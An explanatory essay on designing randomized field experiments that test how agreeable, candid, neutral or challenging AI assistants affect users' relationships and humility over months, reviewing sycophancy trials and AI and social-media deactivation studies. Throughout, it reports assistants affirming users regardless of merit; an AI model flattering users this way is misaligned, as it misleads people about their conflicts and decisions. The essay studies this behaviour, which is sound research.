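# Designing randomized field experiments on how assistant personalities affect users over months

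## The question, and why single conversations do not answer it

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for work and study, and also for advice about their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to deal with a difficult relative. The assistants tend to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers can strengthen or weaken this tendency, so it matters how months of using a more agreeable or a franker assistant affect users' relationships, their beliefs and their willingness to think they may be wrong. One way to find out is a randomized field experiment, in which researchers randomly assign each volunteer one kind of assistant or the other, let the volunteers use it in daily life, and compare the two groups at the end.

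A woman quarrels with her sister every few weeks for six months and describes each quarrel to an assistant. The assistant might take her side every time, or it might take her side only when her account supports it and tell her frankly when she was at fault. By the end, she may be on better or worse terms with her sister and more or less ready to apologize. The experiment has to establish how much of any change comes from the assistant.

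Such conversations are a small share of use but are numerous. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude. Users sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations, and 12% of those concerned relationships. An automatic classifier found sycophantic replies in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships.

### Four kinds of assistant

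An *agreeable* (or sycophantic) assistant affirms the user's views and actions regardless of merit. A *candid* assistant says what it judges to be true, whether or not the user agrees. A *neutral* assistant presents several perspectives and neither agrees nor disagrees. A *challenging* assistant is instructed to question the user's views regardless of merit. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included agreeable, neutral and challenging assistants, but no candid one.

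Candor is different from constant disagreement. If the sister really did break a promise, a candid assistant agrees that she did, while a challenging one looks for the user's share of the blame. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used written instructions to give an OpenAI model an "objective" persona, the closest thing to a candid assistant in the experimental literature. The instructions told it to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. On two-option opinion questions, where 50% agreement means no lean toward the user, this persona matched the user's stated view 54.8% of the time. A contrarian would have scored far below 50%. The same model without special instructions scored 71.7%, so an assistant as it comes from the developer is already fairly agreeable and cannot stand in for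 a neutral one.

Comparing an agreeable assistant with a challenging one mixes the effect of undeserved approval with that of undeserved criticism. Comparing the agreeable assistant with a candid one comes closer to the choice a developer faces.

### Why the comparison needs random assignment

A cheaper approach is to survey people who already use AI a great deal and people who do not. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. But daily users also differed from everyone else in many other ways. They were younger, more often male, and more likely to have household incomes of $100,000 or more (34%, against 18% of the rest). Statistical adjustment can remove the differences that a survey measures, but not those it doesn't, such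 as an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Perlis and colleagues state that their results are consistent with AI use causing depression, depression causing AI use, or neither causing the other.

A survey about the kind of assistant people have would have a further problem, because users partly determine how agreeable their assistants are. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 18% of the guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, and in 9% of those without pushback. People who dislike hearing that they are wrong may therefore receive more agreement than others. If they also have more quarrels, agreeable replies and bad relationships will be correlated even if the replies do no harm. The transcripts are not enough to resolve this either, because they do not show what the same person would have done after a different reply.

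Random assignment solves this problem. A computer, in effect, tosses a coin to place each participant in a group, and these groups are the *arms* of the experiment. Because the assignment does not depend on participants' temper, income or the quality of their marriage, the arms differ at the start only by chance, and these differences shrink as the number of participants grows. If the arms later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference.

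That holds only if the analysis keeps everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to. Suppose that 1,000 people receive a candid assistant and 300 of them give up on it after a few unwelcome replies. Those 300 probably take criticism worse than the other 700, so dropping them would leave a group that takes criticism unusually well to compare with an ordinary one. The *intention-to-treat effect* avoids this. It is the average outcome of everyone assigned to one arm minus the average outcome of everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they used the assistant they received. It differs slightly from the effect of talking to the assistant, because it also counts people who hardly talked to it.

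Researchers usually report such differences in *standard deviation (SD) units*, also written *d*. They divide the difference between arms by the standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies among participants. If answers on a seven-point scale of closeness to one's family have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference of 0.3 points is 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher arm would then be at about the 58th percentile of the lower arm. Using SD units lets researchers compare effects measured on different scales.

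Most of the evidence on agreeable assistants comes from *survey experiments*, in which people recruited online talk to an assistant because the study requires it, then immediately answer questions, all in one session of perhaps twenty minutes. Randomization works as well in these experiments as in any other. In a *field experiment*, participants use their assigned assistant in ordinary life. They decide when to open it and what to tell it, and they can also ask other people and other chatbots. Researchers then measure what happens to them over the following weeks or months.

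### What single conversations have shown

The best-known survey experiments are about personal conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves as the narrator of a dispute in which online readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized the narrator's conduct. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with an assistant for eight rounds.

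After the live chat, people with the agreeable assistant rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). Their willingness to make amends was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75). The willingness measure averaged three statements: that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

In the experiments with imagined disputes, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. The effects on the ratings were larger there than in the live chat, at 2.07 and 1.55 points on being in the right and 1.34 and 1.04 points on making amends. People may be harder to sway about a quarrel whose history they know, and a field experiment deals only with such quarrels.

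The comparison arm matters even more for interpreting these numbers. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one assistant in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite of all three. The second assistant was a challenging one, since it disapproved of whatever the user had done. The researchers had also deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so nobody knows which participants ought to have apologized. The 1.03-point gap is between people pushed in opposite directions, and the experiment cannot show how much of it came from each push because there was no neutral arm. The researchers left one out partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

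A later result suggests the criticism may account for much of the gap. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss conflicts in a single conversation with either an agreeable or a neutral assistant. The agreeable assistant did not lead people to blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results do not contradict each other.

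Other evidence seems at first to point the opposite way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and how far to support a policy. For each decision, participants stated which way they were leaning and then had either no chat, a chat of about three minutes with an assistant resembling ordinary commercial ones, or a similar chat with an assistant instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favoring the side the user already leaned toward.

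Conlon and Schwardmann measured whether people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together or further apart. Without a chat, the final choices of the two groups lay 1.03 SD apart. The ordinary assistant moved people who leaned toward a higher answer down by 0.113 SD, and people who leaned toward a lower answer up by 0.103 SD. The change in the gap is therefore

−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 SD,

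so the chat closed about a fifth of it. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked beforehand to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of whose considerations favored the user's side, most of the narrowing disappeared. The remaining change of −0.033 SD was too small to distinguish from no effect.

Naveed and Fain's experiment is the only one of these with something like a candid arm. It is small, with 200 people split across four personas and each person discussing three policy questions. Participants' confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of the discussions with the objective persona, against 3.6% with the unmodified assistant. Neither average confidence nor the share of people who changed their opinion differed detectably. The overall test for falls in confidence narrowly missed the usual significance threshold once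 the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes. If the pattern is real, candor makes a minority of people less confident and has little effect on most, at least on the first day.

### How both results can hold

The experiments on quarrels and on decisions make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared two assistants with opposite slants. Conlon and Schwardmann's main result compares a slanted assistant with no assistant, so it combines the effect of the slant with the effect of the information a conversation provides. A user who leans toward keeping all her money may hear mostly reasons for keeping it, plus one good reason for giving some away that she had not thought of. The two experiments overlap on whether more sycophancy leaves people closer to where they started, and both found that it does.

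The subject matter also differs. An assistant has a good deal of information about investments and tax that the user lacks, but it has only the user's side of last night's quarrel, so it has less to offer that could change her first view. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that results differed for moral decisions, but the moral decisions they studied involved small sums and strangers. They suggest that sycophancy may do more harm in more personal and political matters.

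They also propose that users discount flattery they have come to expect. If an assistant tilts its advice toward a user's view by *b*, and she expects a tilt of *b*′ and subtracts it, only *b* − *b*′ affects her decision. Ordinary sycophancy would then have little effect, but an unusually sycophantic assistant would still mislead her. Consistent with this, the chats narrowed the gap less among people who used AI less than weekly, who have had fewer chances to learn what to expect.

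A study of real conflicts is less encouraging about such discounting. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict of their own with an agreeable assistant, and some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the assistant's integrity by 0.18 SD. It had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were (−0.08 SD, confidence interval −0.19 to 0.03) or on their willingness to make amends. The warning may have had a small benefit, but people can evidently learn that an assistant flatters them and still be influenced by it, at least within one conversation.

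### From one conversation to half a year

All of these experiments measured people within minutes of a conversation. Suppose the woman with the sister consults her assistant every three weeks, which makes about nine conversations in six months. Let each one shift her view of herself by *e*, and let a fraction *r* of any shift survive until the next conversation. Just after the *n*th conversation the total is

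*e* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

If *e* is 0.1 SD and *n* is 9, the total is 0.1 SD if nothing survives the three weeks, 0.2 SD if half does, and about 0.6 SD if nine-tenths does. A single-session experiment can estimate *e* but not *r*, so the same published result is compatible with either a trivial or a large effect after six months.

There is also no reason to think that *e* stays constant. It would shrink if she gradually learned to discount the flattery, and grow if the assistant became more agreeable over time. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, says that sycophancy tends to worsen the longer a person interacts with a model. Use may also change, since people tend to prefer agreeable assistants and may consult a candid one less often.

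Single-session experiments can record a user's intention to apologize to his or her sister on a seven-point scale, but they don't show whether the user apologizes or how the sister responds. Her response shapes the next quarrel and the user's next account of it. She and other people can also tell the user things that an agreeable assistant will not. The psychologist Anat Perry, in the same article, calls this "social friction" and argues that people learn from it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues point out that, over time, honest friends and relatives may offset the assistant's influence, or months of effortless agreement may make those people seem less satisfying to talk to, so that the user hears less from them. Their trial followed people for three weeks, and they describe what happens over months or years as an open question.

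## The closest trial so far: three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant

The closest trial to a months-long experiment is the fourth of five studies that Ibrahim and colleagues ran between January and April 2026. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all five. For this trial, they recruited 1,400 US adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The results cover 1,364 people in four arms: an agreeable assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one, and no AI.

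People in the three AI arms had four conversations a week for three weeks, each 7 to 20 turns long. For each conversation, they chose a personal topic from a list of 16. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote the topics around questionable plans, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Uncritical approval of such plans can do harm, and the arms should differ more on them than on sensible plans. This makes an effect easier to detect, but probably also larger than it would be in ordinary use.

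All three assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and format. The neutral one needed a second processing step to remove leftover approval from its replies. Participants did not know which version they had. The assistants kept no memory between conversations. Participants in the arm without AI completed only the first and last surveys.

The trial scheduled more conversations in three weeks than the woman with the sister would have in half a year. But her conversations come weeks apart, which gives her time to act on the advice and her sister time to react.

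### What changed and what did not

Ibrahim and colleagues tested their main hypotheses on four primary outcomes. Each week they asked participants how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. At the start and end of the trial, they measured how well participants felt understood by others, how favorably participants rated themselves, and participants' *intellectual humility*, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and the willingness to revise them.

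The table compares the agreeable arm with the neutral one. A negative number means a lower value in the agreeable arm. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of assistant had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the assistant as a source of advice | −0.19 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
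| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above specific people in one's life | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 |

The difference on the advice question was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. People in both arms still leaned toward friends and family, but those with the agreeable assistant did so less. The question was about the assistant they had been using, not AI in general, so the answers partly reflect that people liked the agreeable one better.

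The difference also appeared early and persisted without widening over the three weeks, so the trial offers no sign that the effect on this outcome built up from one conversation to the next. People in the agreeable and neutral arms did feel increasingly understood by their assistant, even though it remembered nothing between sessions, and the rise was steeper in the agreeable arm. Ratings of mood and certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly.

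People with the agreeable assistant felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people with the neutral one. Without the neutral arm, researchers might have attributed the difference in certainty to agreement, when the challenges may have caused most of it.

The result on satisfaction has drawn attention because it concerns life away from the screen. On a seven-point scale, people with the agreeable assistant rated their social interactions at 5.51 on average, against 5.70 in the neutral arm. Ibrahim and colleagues had named satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, one they would examine without resting a main hypothesis on it. They corrected for the number of comparisons within each hypothesis, but not across the whole list of outcomes. A long list produces some low p-values by luck. If a trial measured ten unrelated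 outcomes that the treatment did not affect, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.022 or below would be

1 − (1 − 0.022)¹⁰ ≈ 0.20.

The result is therefore weaker evidence than the same p-value would be for a main hypothesis, but it is a good reason to make satisfaction a primary outcome in the next trial. It also compares only the two assistants, so the agreeable one might have lowered satisfaction or the neutral one might have raised it.

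The three AI arms did not differ detectably in general mood or well-being, though there was weak evidence that people in them felt better than people without AI. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not find that the effects on the primary outcomes were concentrated among people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more prior trust in AI advice.

### What the humility result rules out

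A difference of 0.01 SD that is statistically indistinguishable from zero could come from a precise trial or from a hopelessly small one. The confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, separates the two cases, and the sizes of the arms are enough for a rough calculation. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, reanalyzed the transcripts of the trial and counted 1,015 people in the three AI arms, or about 338 in each. The standard error of a difference between two such arms, in SD units, is

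√(1/338 + 1/338) ≈ 0.077,

and the 95% interval is 0.01 ± 1.96 × 0.077, or about −0.14 to 0.16.

About 16% of people in the AI arms did not complete all their sessions, and leaving them out of the calculation increases the margin from 0.15 to about 0.16. However, Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for each person's humility at the start, which removes some of the noise. If first and last scores correlate at 0.7, which is plausible for a questionnaire repeated after three weeks, the margin falls to about 0.12.

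Either way, the trial makes it unlikely that three weeks with an agreeable assistant lowered humility by much more than 0.15 SD compared with three weeks with a neutral one. The experiment on warning labels used the same figure as a threshold, and counted a warning as having no meaningful benefit only if the interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 SD or more. By that standard, the humility result comes close to showing no meaningful harm over three weeks.

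The three-week trial cannot rule out a slow decline in humility. If an agreeable assistant lowered humility by 0.05 SD every three weeks, the effect would be far too small for this trial to detect. But if none of the loss faded, it would reach 0.43 SD after 26 weeks. A half-year trial might find a loss of that size, a loss that levels off, or no loss at all.

An average of zero might also hide opposing effects. Earlier research on close relationships, which Ibrahim and colleagues cite, found that people who feel understood by a partner become more intellectually humble, perhaps because they have less need to defend themselves. But constant approval might also persuade people that they are usually right. If an agreeable assistant does both, the effects could cancel out on average while some users become humbler and others more certain of their views.

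The result also doesn't contradict the single-session experiments in which an agreeable assistant left people surer that they were in the right. Those experiments measured people's views of one quarrel minutes after a conversation about it, and compared an agreeable assistant with a critical one. The humility survey couldn't include questions about the conversations, because it also went to people who had used no assistant. The woman might become surer that her sister started the last argument and still describe herself as open to correction.

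Conversations with AI can evidently change people's answers to humility questionnaires when designed to do so. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a trial in which 200 people had a conversation designed to encourage humility and another 200 had an unrelated conversation of the same length, with a follow-up after 14 days. So the null result in the three-week trial probably does not mean that humility is too stable for an assistant to affect. Ordinary agreement may influence it only weakly or slowly.

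### Why the explanation is less certain than the effects

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to establish how the agreeable assistant produced its effects. They used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of the assignment into a part that runs through some intermediate variable, the mediator, and a remainder. Let *a* be the effect of the assignment on the mediator, *b* the difference in the outcome that accompanies a one-point difference in the mediator among people in the same arm, and *c*′ the remainder. Then

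total effect = *a* × *b* + *c*′.

The total effect on the preference about advice was 0.37 points. With "feeling understood by the assistant" as the mediator, *a* × *b* was 0.22 points, or 59% of the total. The same calculation gave 48% for how helpful people found the conversations and 34% for how good they felt afterward. These percentages add up to 141%, so they cannot be separate portions of the effect. People who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful and to enjoy it, so each mediator's percentage includes the part of the effect that all three share.

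The gap between how understood people felt by others and by their assistant mediated the effect on satisfaction. People in the neutral arm felt more understood by other people than by the assistant by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the agreeable arm. This narrower gap accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people grew less satisfied because the assistant made them feel almost as understood as the humans in their lives did.

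That may be right, but random assignment only justifies treating *a* as a causal effect. The trial didn't randomize how understood people felt, so *b* is a correlation, with the same weaknesses as the surveys of heavy and light AI users. Imagine a man who falls out with his wife in the second week. He feels less understood by the people around him, which narrows his gap, and less satisfied with his social life. A few dozen people like him would make *b* large even if the gap had no influence on satisfaction.

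The paper adds that, once the analysis accounts for the gap, the remaining effect on satisfaction is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13). But 59% of the original difference remains, about 0.11 points, which is too small for the trial to distinguish from zero. A stronger test would assign the mediator itself, for example by comparing an assistant that shows it has understood a person but doesn't take her side to one that takes her side curtly.

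### What the companion studies add

The other four studies are short, and two of them make the relational explanation more plausible. In one, 228 people described a situation on which they wanted advice and rated the kinds of support they would value, either from someone close or from an AI. They wanted care (*d* = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64) more from a person. In the other, 391 people discussed their situation with an agreeable or a neutral assistant. The agreeable one scored higher on care (by 0.54 SD) and recognition of strengths (by 0.73 SD), but not detectably higher on practical advice. An agreeable assistant therefore seems to provide the kinds of support that people usually want from those close to them.

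The third study comes closest to supporting the satisfaction result. After one conversation with an agreeable or neutral assistant, 592 people predicted how discussing the same problem with someone they would normally confide in would go. Those who had talked to the agreeable assistant expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). Because people were randomly assigned to an assistant, these comparisons avoid the weakness of the mediation analysis. But they concern expectations, and nobody checked whether the later conversations took place or were harder.

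In the fifth study, 500 people talked briefly with all three assistants, unlabeled and in random order, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the agreeable assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often cited its objectivity.

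If participants in a longer trial can choose or adjust their assistant, people who enjoy agreement will end up in one group and people who value objectivity in another, and the comparison will no longer be fair.

### Longer use, freer use and a candid arm

A three-week trial can show that a difference outlasts a single conversation, but not whether people tire of agreement, learn to discount it or gradually stop calling friends. Ibrahim and colleagues detected no change in time spent with others, but such habits may take months to shift.

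The participants also talked to their assistants because the study paid them about $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for completing every session. Cheng and colleagues' transcripts contain 95,405 messages in 11,273 conversations, or about 8.5 per conversation. The minimum was seven turns, so many people evidently stopped soon after they were allowed to. In ordinary life the woman opens her assistant when she is upset, says as much as she likes, and may find that it remembers the last quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues expect memory to matter because it could increase sycophancy and make people feel understood with less effort.

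The lack of a candid arm is a harder problem. In their reanalysis, Cheng and colleagues measured how often people asked the assistant for a verdict, such as what to do, who was right or what another person meant, or asked it to write something personal for them. Such requests made up 5.4% of messages in the agreeable arm and 5.5% in the challenging arm, but 4.4% in the neutral arm. The agreeable and challenging assistants have little in common except that both take positions, as a candid assistant would. Some of the difference between the agreeable and neutral arms may therefore come from having an adviser with opinions, an effect a candid assistant might also produce.

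Nearly all the topics involved questionable plans, so a candid assistant would have objected most of the time and might have looked much like the challenging one. A trial can distinguish the two only if it includes occasions when the user is right, which are common in everyday use.

Finally, all the outcome data came from the people using the assistant. Their satisfaction was lower but their time together with others was not, which Ibrahim and colleagues interpret as a change in perception rather than behavior. But people can spend the same hours with a sister while being less patient with her or apologizing less often, and they may not notice the change. The trial did not include the friends, partners and relatives who would notice.

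## What trials that take away social media or AI can show

Ibrahim and colleagues had to pay people to hold conversations they might not otherwise have had. Social media researchers have more practice experimenting on existing habits. Their usual method is the *deactivation experiment*, in which they pay randomly chosen users to stop using a service for a time. In 2026, researchers applied this method to ChatGPT.

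These experiments have solved practical problems that a trial of agreeable and candid assistants will also face, such as checking that participants follow their assignments. But they measure the effect of having a service rather than the effect of having one version of it instead of another. A study's *estimand* is the exact effect it sets out to estimate, including what is compared with what, for whom and over what time. Two trials can have different estimands even if they study the same topic and use the same questionnaire.

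### How a deactivation experiment works

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that took Facebook away from people for the four weeks around the US midterm elections of November 2018. Later researchers have reused much of the trial's design.

"The Welfare Effects of Social Media" recruited participants through Facebook advertisements for a study of "internet browsing", because an advertisement that mentioned quitting would have attracted people who already wanted to quit. Screening kept people who said they used Facebook for more than 15 minutes and at most 10 hours a day. Everyone also had to agree to two 24-hour breaks from Facebook, whichever arm they were assigned to. About 1.9 million people saw the advertisement, and 2,897 were randomized.

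Each participant then named the smallest payment they would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The computer revealed its offer only afterward. If the offer was higher than this minimum, the participant received the full offer for staying off. If it was lower, there was no deal. Participants therefore had reason to state their true minimum, since asking for too much could lose them a worthwhile deal and asking for too little could commit them to a bad one. The median minimum was $100.

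The offer also served as the random assignment. About a third of participants drew $102 and nearly all the others drew $0. Allcott and colleagues compared only people who had asked for less than $102: 580 who drew $102 and 1,081 who drew $0. Because everyone had named their price before seeing the offer, the two groups differed only by chance. The 39% who wanted $102 or more were left out of both groups, which kept the comparison fair but meant it couldn't measure effects on them.

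A program checked compliance by visiting the treatment group's public profile pages about four times a day, since a page disappears while its account is inactive. It found these accounts inactive on 90% of its visits, compared with 2% for the control group. The program emailed anyone who had come back too early. Participants also answered daily text messages about their mood.

The main final survey, or *endline*, came after four weeks and repeated the questions asked at the start of the study. All but 24 of the 1,661 people completed it. At a shorter follow-up in December, the treatment group was still using the Facebook app about 22% less than the control group.

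Because some people went back to Facebook early, the intention-to-treat effect understates what stopping does. Allcott and colleagues therefore report the *complier average causal effect*, the effect on people who stop because the researchers assigned them to. In the simplest case,

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect / (share who stop in the treatment arm − share who stop in the control arm).

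Here the denominator is about 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so a reported effect of 0.09 SD corresponds to an intention-to-treat effect of about 0.08 SD. The division is valid only if the assignment affects people solely by making them stop, which may not hold because a $102 payment might also slightly improve their mood.

### Four to six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

In the 2018 trial, leaving Facebook improved an index of well-being by 0.09 SD. It also lowered an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD and knowledge of the news by 0.19 SD. People gained about an hour a day and reported spending more time with friends and family (0.16 SD) and more time watching television alone. They did not list more friends they had met in person in the previous week.

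*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger trial, which academics and Meta, the owner of both platforms, ran together before the 2020 presidential election. The main analysis covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. This time the researchers offered a fixed $25 a week for leaving the platform, and only people who accepted could take part. They then randomly assigned 27% of participants to leave for six weeks, for $150, and the other 73% to leave for one week, for $25.

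Paying the control group to stop as well helped guard against two problems. If control participants had simply carried on, only the treatment group would have thought they were in a study about quitting, and they might have reported feeling better because they guessed that the researchers expected it. This is a *demand effect*. People who had hoped to earn money by quitting but received no offer might also have skipped the endline. Losing participants before the final measurement is called *attrition*, and it can make the arms differ if one arm loses more people, or different kinds of people, than the other.

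If the control group takes a one-week break while the treatment group stays away for six weeks, everyone experiences leaving and returning and has the same idea of what the study is about. But the groups still receive different payments, and the trial measures the effect of five additional weeks away rather than six weeks against none. A trial of assistant personalities can avoid both problems because everyone can use an assistant for the same period and receive the same payment.

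Staying off Facebook for the additional weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Only the Facebook result passed the researchers' preset significance threshold after correction for the trial's 61 main outcomes. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, the change was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

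Interpreting these effects requires knowing what people did instead. More than a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phone use. Leaving Facebook cut their time on its app by 37 minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram moved all of that time to other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with other apps, not with time offline. Similarly, if the woman who quarrels with her sister lost her assistant, she might talk to a friend about the next quarrel, use a search engine or consult nobody, and the effect of losing the assistant would depend on which she did.

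Participants in a large trial can also be atypical. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1% completed the experiment, mainly because few people click on study invitations.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 306 ChatGPT users to give up all AI assistants for 14 days and another 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and read the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, including those held on a phone. It could not detect the use of other chatbots on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants' reports for that. Of the people in the two-week arm who completed the endline, 81% had complied fully.

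The researchers surveyed participants five times between the start and the endline, and also used *experience sampling*, which consists of short, often daily surveys about what a person has just done or felt. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week arm than in the one-day arm (p = 0.028). This p-value implies a confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. People in the two-week arm also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Their emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change detectably.

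Two weeks after the endline, when participants were free to use AI again, 442 of them answered a follow-up survey. Loneliness was 0.16 SD lower in the two-week arm. This does not show that the effect had grown, because fewer people answered and the analysis was different. People in that arm also said they were still using AI less, although the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no detectable difference. The break may have left them with lasting social habits, or they may have kept away from AI for longer.

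The results call for caution because everyone knew how long they had given up AI for, and the bonus for complying was $80 in one arm and $5.71 in the other. Dropout was also uneven despite the one-day break, with 26% of the control group missing the endline survey, compared with 14% of the treatment group. The researchers had planned to compare only the first and last surveys, but their main analysis used all of them. They report that the planned comparison, adjusted for dropout, gave results of similar size in the same direction.

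Everyone in the trial had said beforehand that they would give up AI for $40 a week, so it left out anyone who would want more than $80 for two weeks without it. Those left out may include people whose work depends on AI and people who confide in it most. The second group matters a great deal in a study of relationship advice. Such limits can exclude many people. For comparison, *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2026) found that the average value users placed on a month's access to a platform ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook.

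A trial that replaces one assistant with another does not need this rule, because nobody has to go without an assistant. It would still miss people who refuse to switch.

The trial also provides little evidence about how an assistant's agreeableness affects users. Most participants (84%) said they used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations were relationships or personal reflection. When Zhao and colleagues asked the two-week arm how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers described turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues. A candid assistant that gave equally useful answers would presumably replace as many of these conversations as an agreeable one.

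Some notation makes the difference clearer. Let Y(*x*) be how close the woman would feel to her sister after six months with assistant *x*. She has one such value, or *potential outcome*, for each assistant she might receive, but researchers can observe only one of them. Random assignment lets them estimate the average of each potential outcome from the people who received that assistant. A deactivation experiment estimates the average of

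Y(no AI) − Y(usual assistant),

whereas a trial of personalities estimates the average of

Y(candid) − Y(agreeable).

The effect of removing assistants can't be used to work out the effect of changing their personality, or vice versa. If assistants affect relationships only by replacing conversations with people, removing them could have a large effect while changing their personality has none. If assistants harm relationships by agreeing with users but help them by the same amount by giving good practical advice, removal would have no effect on average, while a change of personality could have a large effect.

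### Changing a service instead of removing it

Experiments that change what people see on social media are a closer model. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 election. For three months, one group kept the usual feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts, and the other saw the newest posts first. The change did not detectably affect political polarization, though other researchers have since disputed how to interpret this result.

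The newest-first feed led people to spend much less time on the platforms. It also showed them more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Any of these changes could have affected attitudes, and some may have offset others.

The same would happen with assistants. Suppose people assigned to a candid assistant use it a third less than people assigned to an agreeable one, and end up less lonely. The candor may have helped them directly, or they may have benefited from using less AI, as Zhao and colleagues' participants seem to have done. A developer deciding whether to change a product needs to know the total effect of assigning a candid assistant, which includes both. But a researcher studying the effect of disagreement itself has to separate them.

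Altering a service rather than removing it also makes it easier to keep participants unaware of their arm, because they may not notice that posts appear in a different order. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and kept participants unaware in this way. A browser extension reordered, removed or added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, and the trial compared five altered feeds with the platforms' own. One altered feed promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from a range of credible outlets.

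Taken together, the five feeds lowered an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 SD. They did not detectably change well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). The extension worked only on computers, and most social media use takes place on phones, so the treatment reached only part of participants' use.

Keeping people in the study was also difficult. The first survey drew 16,823 responses and the last 3,739. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covered the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Stray and colleagues found no difference in dropout between arms, which makes it less likely that excluding the rest distorted the comparison.

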